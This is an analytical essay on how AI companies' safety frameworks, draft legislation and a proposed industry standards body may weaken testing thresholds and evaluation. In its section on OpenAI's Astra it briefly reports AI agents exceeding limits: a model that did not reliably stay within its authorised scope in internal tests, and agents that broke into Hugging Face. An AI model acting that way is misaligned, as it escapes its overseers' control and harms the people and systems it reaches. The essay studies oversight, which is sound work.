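A company can avoid stronger safeguards without falsifying a test. It can redefine what level counts as dangerous, accept different evidence, test later, or require less once a model reaches that level. Most of the documented examples come from Anthropic because it publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them, which can make it look worse than companies that explain less.

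In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a threshold. The ability became a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic said the level of ability it had first chosen didn't justify those safeguards.

A newer change concerns the threshold for AI that does AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic settled a debated case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to the old speed. Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed, even though progress is twice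 as fast as it would otherwise have been, because it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement and progress in this case is not accelerating.

That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but the threshold also determines when Anthropic must have outsiders review its risk reports. Anthropic must do so only if a report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body alongside the board, asks for a review. If the threshold's definition excludes a case, outside review of that case is therefore optional unless the Trust asks for it.

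Anthropic has changed the required evidence too. It originally named the tests in advance and aimed for a sixfold safety margin between current models and the next threshold. Since 2024 it has instead asked its staff to make a case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It argued that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin. That year it also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers give a model several attempts and keep the best. Heron, the imaginary model, triggers an alarm or not depending on whether it gets one attempt or ten. Anthropic considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

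Readers can learn more from a reasoned case than from an outdated test, but outsiders can't check the case as easily as they can compare a test score with a numerical threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

The test date matters because models improve between tests. After finishing one round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the maximum interval from three months to six, unless a large increase in effective computing power required a test sooner. It said the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. Suppose the alarm level is a 20% success rate on a dangerous task, and Heron's rate is 10% today and doubles every three months through better tools. A test after three months would detect that Heron had reached the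 alarm level, but if the test came after six months, the rate would be 40% and Heron would have spent three months above the alarm level without anyone knowing.

Finally, in May 2025 Anthropic kept the threshold but reduced the protection it triggered, no longer requiring defences against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. It reasoned that the main danger came from many users getting round the model's safeguards.

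Each of these changes loosened a constraint, though several may have improved the policy. Anthropic tightened the policy in other changes, adding a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for weapons in 2025, and giving the trust the power to approve outside reviewers in 2026. The log doesn't show a steady loosening, at least until the rewrite of February 2026.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

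*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under the old policy Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but it calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments".

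Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development is competition. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

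Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and pushed for the change, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to it. But if crossing a threshold would cost a company billions, the employees who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. Weaker consequences might therefore lead to more honest testing. The new policy also requires Anthropic to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

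This argument supports separating the people who measure from the people who pay for the result. It doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the consequence, since an outside tester could have made the measurement instead. Anthropic could reply that few such testers exist and that an outside test would do nothing about its competitors.

People also dispute how firm the old promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, though he accepts that the company gave many people a different impression. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the piece quoted an earlier promise to delay development "if needed", and found it odd to read this as applying only when other developers delayed too.

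Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding protections attached to them. Anthropic could then drop its promise to pause without changing the document that California enforces. Even a material change to that document would only have required Anthropic to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the thinner framework, because it is easy to pass.

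### A rival's model as the baseline

The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model past its AI research threshold, it will delay its own model until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors" and delay its model until it does. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

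Two of these clauses can raise Anthropic's safeguards, but none commits Anthropic to a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards. In that situation, Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It must then publish how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing even where no clause requires it.

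This kind of reasoning can lower safeguards across an industry. Suppose the developers of Heron and a rival model, Kestrel, both promise to block 99% of dangerous requests. Each company's framework allows a weaker filter if a comparable model is already on the market, as long as the company's own model lets through at most one more dangerous request in a hundred than the rival's. Strict filters annoy customers by refusing some harmless requests, so each company relaxes its filter whenever its framework allows.

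| What happens | Heron blocks | Kestrel blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models launch | 99% | 99% |
| Users find a trick that gets past Kestrel's filter | 99% | 97% |
| Heron's developer uses its clause | 96% | 97% |
| Kestrel's developer uses its clause instead of repairing the filter | 96% | 95% |
| Heron's developer uses its clause again | 94% | 95% |

Heron now lets through six dangerous requests in a hundred instead of one. Both companies have followed their frameworks, and each can truthfully report that it added only one point to the risk its rival already posed. But most of that risk exists because the companies relaxed their filters in response to each other.

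A small change to the clause, requiring any company that used it to remain stricter than its rival, would stop the slide. Heron's developer could then only go down to just above 97%, and Kestrel's developer would have no looser model to cite. Anthropic's policy has no one-point allowance, and the word "unavoidably" should exclude risks that a rival took on only in response to Anthropic, but Anthropic itself would decide which risks were unavoidable.

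A fixed baseline is safer because a rival's latest release can't change it. OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta, by contrast, asks how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. If "uniquely" means compared with other companies' models as well, the second company to release a dangerous model might never cross the threshold.

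California's lawmakers dealt with part of this problem in their definition of catastrophic risk. They excluded dangerous information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models include today's large language models, so Heron's developer can't excuse an answer by showing that Kestrel gives the same one.

### Broken rules and convenient readings

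The Midas Project accuses other developers of failing to follow their frameworks. Gallagher describes three cases.

| Company | Its rule | Alleged breach | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models rated High in cybersecurity need safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend | It released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with measures that, by its own account, might not appear to meet this standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule covered only models that can also act independently for long periods |
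| Google | A material increase in performance requires new evaluations | It updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and pointed to its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro | It had run additional evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe |
| xAI | It will not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a particular benchmark | A week after publishing the rule, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The rule did not apply to a coding model |

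The xAI case is the easiest to judge because the figure, 71.9, is above the threshold of 50. Few frameworks set numerical thresholds, and METR notes that xAI and the coding company Magic rely on them more heavily than most. A company that states its threshold precisely is more likely to be caught exceeding it, which gives other companies a reason to stay vague.

OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards therefore depended on a measurement it couldn't yet make reliably. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the original wording was clear.

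If the critics are right, these companies broke sound rules, which is closer to researcher bias than to a captured standard. A regulator could respond by enforcing the rules. The standard itself would change if other developers adopted OpenAI's reading and testers came to treat it as normal. This could happen without any company editing its framework, so it wouldn't appear in any log of changes.

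### Fifty people or a billion dollars

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

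Both figures in Anthropic's draft bill appear in SB 53, which California enacted a year earlier, though Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* presented the 50-death threshold as Anthropic's own. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the company took both figures directly from California law, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft also requires only a risk of such harm, so a court could act before anyone died.

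In California, the figures help define which risks a developer must plan for and report on, but in the draft they determine when the government may stop a model. A high figure in California means that companies write less about smaller dangers, while a high figure in the draft means that the government cannot stop a model over those dangers. Regulators similarly put a rule to a more demanding use than its original one when they relied on good laboratory records to decide which toxicology studies to trust.

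Anthropic's draft also changed the wording around the figures. It requires an imminent risk, while California's definition requires a "foreseeable and material" one. California's list of causes is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons. In June, Anthropic had proposed that governments have the power to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Imminence is hard to prove with an evaluation, because testers can show that Heron could help a beginner make a weapon, but not that somebody is about to try.

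Congress already had an alternative in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. CFO Dive reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department suspend a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft would make the department persuade a federal court first, and would bar every other agency from suspending a model. Both proposals require imminence, so Anthropic's draft makes suspension harder mainly by requiring the court's approval.

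Cimino defended the court's role as protection against abuse of a substantial power. Anthropic had recently experienced that power when the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Mowshowitz replied that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so officials should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

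After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its bill that would override state laws (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Cimino also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft. Anthropic would benefit from a high bar for stopping models, and it had a stricter bill to compare its own with, but a draft cannot be a captured standard. The case for capture would be much stronger if Congress adopted the draft's bar without explaining why the stricter one was worse.

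### What OpenAI's decisions on Astra show

Company thresholds can also constrain the companies that wrote them. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that presents a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm", and promises to protect such a model even during development. In August it had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It then limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

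These decisions show that a real model could reach OpenAI's highest threshold and that the company was willing to say so. Two days after the rating, OpenAI began to release Astra in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. This was consistent with its framework, which requires safeguards at the Critical level rather than a ban.

But a very capable model would cross a lenient threshold as well as a strict one. If Heron succeeded in 99% of its attempts, it would cross the threshold whether testers allowed one attempt or ten. Only a model with a success rate between about 7% and 50% would reveal which rule they were using. Similarly, the best evidence about OpenAI's threshold would come from models it rated just below Critical, if outsiders could test them under stricter conditions.

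Later that month OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The decision probably cost OpenAI more than the Critical rating did, since a restricted model still earns money.

It is weaker evidence about the standard, though. In December 2025, METR listed the risks in OpenAI's framework as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with no separate category for whether a model stays within authorised limits. Unless OpenAI has since added a threshold for this, its managers used their own judgement, a few weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Managers with less public scrutiny or a closer competitor could judge a similar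 result differently without breaking any rule. If OpenAI wrote the test and the failing score into its framework, California law would require its managers to justify any later change, and other developers would have a strict rule to copy.

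## Who sits on the bodies that write the standards

A testing rule that a committee or industry body has adopted is harder to drop than one that a company has copied from another, and easier for lawmakers to borrow. Companies care a great deal about the wording of such rules and can usually send more people to argue about it than anyone else. How much this helps them depends on how the body works and whether anyone outside it can overrule it.

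### How influence works inside a committee

Suppose a committee has to decide how many attempts testers should give an AI model at each dangerous task. Ten of its twenty members work for AI developers, and the rest come from universities, nonprofits and government. One of the developers makes Heron, the imaginary model that completes such tasks in 10% of attempts.

If the committee meets once a month for two years, and each meeting takes a day plus two days of reading, every member gives up 72 working days. A large developer can pay an employee to do this as part of the job, while a professor has to fit it around teaching. If the ten company members come to 95% of the meetings and the ten other members come to half of them, companies will on average hold 9.5 of the 14.5 occupied seats, or about 66%, even though the membership list is evenly split.

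Whoever writes the first draft has a further advantage, because everyone else has to argue for changes. Suppose the draft answers 40 questions, including the time limit and which tools the model may use, and the committee has time to argue about ten of them. Even if the drafter loses all ten arguments, the other 30 answers stay as written. Companies are often well placed to supply the draft because they already have a working method. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which other AI companies adopt responsible practices that Anthropic, the company he leads, has shown to be possible. He adds that this works better for a company that is ahead. Such a race may well make the whole industry safer, but it also makes the leading company's methods the natural starting point for everyone else's rules.

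The committee needs to know how much extra attempts matter with current models, and the developers hold most of the data. A developer's engineer can truthfully report that extra attempts made little difference in three of the company's evaluations and leave out a fourth in which they made a large difference, and the other members won't know to ask about it.

Standards committees usually try to work by consensus, which normally means that no important group keeps objecting, though it doesn't require unanimity. A member may therefore be able to block a rule just by continuing to object, but how much that achieves depends on what happens if the committee fails to agree. Suppose the developers would accept up to three attempts per task but prefer no rule to a stricter one. The critics want ten attempts but would rather have three than no rule. If failure means no rule, the critics will probably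 settle for three. Heron would then score about 27%, still well below an alarm level of 50%. If instead a ten-attempt rule applied until the committee agreed on a replacement, the critics could refuse anything weaker, even with the same members and voting rules.

Members also decide what to leave out, as the American ventilation society did with the health effects of second-hand smoke. A committee on AI testing could write sensible, detailed rules for record-keeping but let each tester choose the number of attempts. A critic would find no bad rule to object to, and Heron's developer could keep allowing one attempt and truthfully advertise that it follows the standard.

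All of this can happen without dishonesty, and it can help other members too. A university group that arrives with a good draft has the same advantage as a company, but companies more often have the staff, data and money to prepare one.

### What experts and news reports can establish

Outsiders rarely see a committee at work, so researchers have interviewed people who follow AI policy closely. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US policy from universities, government and civil society. The paper defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

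They sort industry influence into 15 mechanisms, several of which could operate inside a committee. One is procedural obstruction, and their first example is a company that joins a standards committee and repeatedly stalls discussion. In their summary, they suggest remedies for most of the mechanisms, but for this one they only call for more research.

Fifteen of the 17 experts named agenda-setting as a way the AI industry influences policy. Thirteen named direct advocacy, such as lobbying, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named the selective release or withholding of information. Agenda-setting includes the power to set "default standards, measurement metrics, and regulatory approaches", which is relevant to evaluation standards. But it also includes spreading arguments against regulation and steering policy debates towards some problems. An expert who mentioned only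 those arguments would still be counted, so the 15 may include some who hadn't seen companies set the defaults for testing.

Wei and colleagues interviewed three groups, none of which represents the companies. Company employees might have described some of the same events as technical advice. Experts in a small field also read the same articles and talk to one another, so 15 similar answers are weaker evidence than 15 independent observations. Interviews are still one of the few ways to learn about conduct that leaves no public record. A historian can use them to decide which meetings to look into, but would need the drafts to show that a particular rule changed.

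Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, tested the list on 25 articles, and then applied it to 75 articles from Reuters. They found 249 instances across the 100 articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and ways of getting round the law, such as contentious readings of privacy or copyright rules. One of the arguments that most often accompanied these was that regulation stifles innovation.

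These counts reflect what journalists reported and how the researchers classified it. A copyright lawsuit makes news the day someone files it, but a change from ten attempts to three in a committee's fourth draft will probably never be reported. The rarity of standards work in such a sample is therefore weak evidence of how often companies influence it. Birhane and colleagues also cite a finding that 67% of the people the *New York Times* quoted in its AI coverage represented technology companies and 6% represented civil society. Reporters who rely that heavily on companies may miss some of what the companies would rather not discuss. The researchers describe their study as descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs.

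Neither study compares a rule with a workable alternative, so neither can show that a testing standard reveals less than it should. They are more useful as lists of methods that companies have reportedly used.

### Europe's standards and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act states many requirements in general terms and leaves the details to standards that CEN and CENELEC committees are drafting. Once the EU has officially listed such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements. A weak standard would therefore lower what the law requires in practice.

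Birhane and colleagues write that the EU has relied on civil society to help shape its digital rules, but that numerous investigations show the technology industry has outsized influence over regulatory standards. One way to check this is to count a committee's members by employer, but consultants are hard to classify. Suppose a committee has 100 members, of whom 40 work for companies, 20 are consultants and 40 come from elsewhere. Industry holds 60% of the seats if the consultants are counted with the companies and 40% if they aren't, and the right figure depends on who the consultants' clients are.

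The companies don't all want the same thing. A manufacturer that builds an AI model into medical devices will be blamed if the model fails, so it has reason to want tests that expose faults. A count of committee members that groups this manufacturer with the developer that sold it the model hides their conflicting interests. It would be more informative to count the employees of companies whose products the standard will test, and to record who wrote each draft and who attended the meetings.

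Defenders of the European system can also point out that national standards bodies, not individual experts, cast the formal votes on a European standard. This limits the power of a majority of company experts, but only partly, because the experts write the text that the national bodies vote on, and the national delegations may include the same companies.

The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose models like Heron. Birhane and colleagues write that industry took part in drafting it and that it was "diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights became optional. If they are right, a text can become much weaker even while officials are in charge of it. They cite the code and a call for deregulation by the president of the European Commission as examples of governments weakening rules. Politicians may have wanted a lighter code mainly for their own reasons, such as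 helping European AI companies catch up, rather than because companies lobbied for it. It is hard to tell which explanation is right when people move between government and industry. For example, Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, became an adviser to the French AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it.

The charge also concerns human rights, which leaves open what happened to the rules for testing. The finished code still requires signatories to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. To show that the drafters weakened outside evaluation, a critic would have to trace that requirement through the drafts. For example, an early draft might require outside testing of every high-risk model, and a later one might let a developer skip the test if a similar model had already passed. The exception might spare testers redundant work. It might also let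 Heron onto the market because it resembles its rival, Kestrel, even though the two differ in the one respect that matters. Companies' comments between the two drafts would show who asked for the exception, and a reply from the drafters would show whether they considered the risk.

### The companies plan their own authority

In the United States, the largest AI developers already coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. In the Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, Amodei says the Forum will play a vital role in "coordinating best practices and sharing research" on safety. Three of the Forum's founders now want a body with more authority.

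In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before their release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. Later that month The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

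Most of the details come from unnamed people close to the project, and The Next Web had not independently verified them (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In early December there was no public sign that SAFA had launched, so its founders can still change the plan.

According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would work out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made, and set up a system for qualifying independent auditors. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself.

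Turning promises into standards could be an improvement, because it would settle the test methods that vague promises leave open. But the founders would be deciding what their own promises mean. If one company now allows ten attempts, another five and the third one, the easiest rule for all three to accept is a minimum of one. Two of the companies could then test less thoroughly than they do today and still comply.

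The power to qualify auditors may matter even more. Some check on auditors is necessary, since otherwise a developer could hire a friendly firm with no technical skill and call the result an independent audit. But SAFA would decide both how to test and who counts as a competent tester. Suppose it adopts a one-attempt rule, and an auditor insists on ten attempts because she thinks the rule hides danger. If SAFA decides that she failed to follow the standard, she could lose her qualification and her clients. Yet others would need her results to see that the rule was bad. A qualification system could avoid this by requiring the standard test and letting auditors add their own.

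SAFA would also write the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. A developer whose model falls just below the threshold for evaluation avoids every other rule, so the choice of these benchmarks could matter more than any detail of the tests.

The names under discussion show how few people have both the necessary knowledge and distance from the companies. 李 lists Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluator METR, as a possible scientific adviser. The list also includes Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Some people on the list had not been formally approached, so they may not know about it or may not be interested. Both Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, and a body without such people would write worse tests. But as an adviser, Barnes would help write rules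 that METR might have to follow, and Christiano would have ties to a developer, its standards body and the government's testers. Wei and colleagues list such shared networks as a separate mechanism of influence, because officials may more readily accept the views of people they know.

### Why FINRA is an incomplete model

SAFA's founders based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe FINRA as a self-regulatory organisation funded by the industry and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Under the reported plan, the industry would also fund SAFA, but no federal agency would supervise it.

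| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The brokerage industry | Mostly the AI industry, if it follows Hassabis's proposal |
| Who supervises it | The SEC | No government body |
| Who can reject its rules | The SEC, which reviews most rule changes | No government body |
| Who must join | Most US brokerage firms, by law | Undecided |
| How it enforces its rules | It can fine firms and expel them | Undecided |

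The SEC's power over rules matters most for preventing capture. A supervisor that only checked whether FINRA's inspectors were honest would miss a bad rule. FINRA generally has to submit rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment, so an investor or a rival firm can object to a rule before it takes effect. SAFA could publish its drafts too, but its founders could ignore the comments.

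Compulsory membership also makes expulsion a stronger penalty. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep selling securities to the public, but a developer that SAFA expelled would face some embarrassment and could keep selling its model, unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership.

Public supervision doesn't guarantee protection against capture, because the SEC could come under the influence of the firms it oversees. A new AI regulator would also lack the expertise that the SEC has had decades to build. FINRA has thousands of member firms, whereas three companies are planning SAFA, and their models would be among the first it evaluates. A large membership doesn't prevent capture, but it does make it harder for any one firm to write a rule around its own product.

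Industry funding is hard to avoid in either case. Hassabis wrote that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He argued that the body would need a lot of money to hire world-class specialists and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. A compulsory levy would meet that need and give companies less leverage than voluntary contributions would, because a developer couldn't stop paying after a result it disliked. Only a government can impose one on developers that don't want to join.

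### Expertise, speed and the burden on rivals

Stan reports that the three companies first wanted federal supervision, but that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Wallstreetcn reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. If this is accurate, the lobbying against public oversight that influenced the outcome came from companies other than the three now accused of writing their own rules.

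The government's own testers may not be able to fill the gap. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), industry insiders doubt that CAISI has the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models. The insiders have an interest in saying so, but anyone can check the claim about money by comparing CAISI's budget with the cost of the tests. A committee starting from scratch would also need months to learn what the developers' engineers already know, while new models kept appearing.

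At the end of November, Amodei outlined principles for legislation that would make testing, auditing and embedded evaluators compulsory. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's copy of an Axios article. The article notes that there had been no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since his first essay. This supports the companies' claim that they are ready to accept more than Washington has been willing to demand.

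On 10 November, Australia announced that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluations and report incidents, and that a new regulator would enforce this. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft legislation and left the definitions and thresholds for later. If SAFA publishes its standards first, Australian officials with a deadline may well borrow them. By moving quickly, the three companies would then gain influence even in countries whose governments have not stalled.

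Many of the objections to the plan are about competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts the need for guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. If compliance costs $30 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $60 million would spend half.

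An exemption for small developers would solve much of this, and SAFA's first round of evaluations is expected to leave out Meta and many developers of open models. But if their models become capable enough, those developers could later fall under rules that SAFA wrote without them. The founders would give up little by offering them seats at the start, although Zuckerberg might refuse one, since he has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to answer for its own products.

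A company that runs its model on its own servers can easily follow a rule that requires developers to watch for dangerous requests and cut off the users who make them. Open-weight developers cannot, because users download the models and run them on their own computers. The rule would therefore remove a whole group of competitors. That might be justified if their models posed a danger that no other safeguard could control, and safety advocates do worry about models that people can download and alter. Whether such a rule is fair depends on whether the test that triggers it measures danger in the same way for both kinds of model, and on whether open developers may meet the same goal by other means, such as removing dangerous knowledge before release.

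The founders have a commercial motive to worry about open models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the magazine that many of the companies' safety views were "very genuinely held" but that the companies were also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Sincere concern and commercial interest can coexist in one person, and although a committee can't settle which of them produced a proposal, it can ask whether the proposal would make sense if a competitor had made it.

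The critics have interests as well. Cohere's models compete with those of all three founders, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture because companies may make them to avoid rules that would protect the public. In the classic theory of capture, established firms welcome strict rules that keep newcomers out, but Wei and colleagues point out that industry can also capture policy by keeping rules weak.

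A standard can be expensive to follow and still reveal little about a model's dangers. Suppose SAFA required a 300-page safety report and a certified auditor for every model, but allowed only one attempt at each dangerous task. Small rivals would struggle to pay for the report and the auditor, while Heron would pass the test at 10%. Critics who call the rules too heavy and those who call them too light would both be right. Anyone judging SAFA's first standards should therefore look separately at how much a rule costs to follow and how much its result reveals.

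The companies would also need some protection from competition law to agree on certain rules. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging". A waiver that covers testing methods is much easier to defend than one that covers release dates, because an agreement to give every model ten attempts at a dangerous task is unlikely to harm customers, while an agreement to delay new models might protect the public and spare each company from being overtaken. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but notes that Anthropic is currently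 winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

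## How outside evaluators depend on the companies they test

Even when companies help write the testing rules, outside evaluators could test a model differently and publish what they find, but they usually need the developer's cooperation. NPR describes the balance of power as lopsided, because evaluators have no uniform rules to point to when a company refuses a request. Evaluators depend on developers for access to models and sometimes for money, often need permission to publish, and hire from the same small pool of specialists.

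Each dependency can make a single report less critical. It can also change the shared standard if evaluators accept a restriction in their first agreements and everyone later treats that restriction as normal.

### Money

Some companies pay the evaluators who assess them. Anthropic will directly fund the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Even if Accenture's testers are scrupulous, a harsh report could put far more business at risk than the evaluation contract. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

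Payment affects the testing standard when developers can choose which evaluator to pay. Suppose one evaluation firm insists on giving a model ten attempts at each dangerous task and another accepts a single attempt. If developers prefer the second firm, its method will spread, as in Holman and Bruner's selection model.

METR has avoided most of this problem. It relies on donations and refuses any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its list of announcements, *Updates*, reports about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. But companies do give it free tokens, the units of text they normally charge customers to process.

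Free credits can influence an evaluation method without anyone intending it. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several AI agents on a single benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. Suppose one attempt at every task in a test costs $20,000, and the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that succeeds on 10% of attempts, donates $50,000 in credits. The evaluator can afford two attempts per task and will report a score of about 19%, instead of the 65% that ten attempts would give. If developers usually donate about that much, evaluators will start to see two attempts as the proper number.

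A wealthy evaluator could pay for the other eight attempts itself. But if Heron is unreleased, even a wealthy evaluator can't get access unless the developer agrees.

### Access

Even governments depend on developers for access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the safeguards in the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not verify the claim.

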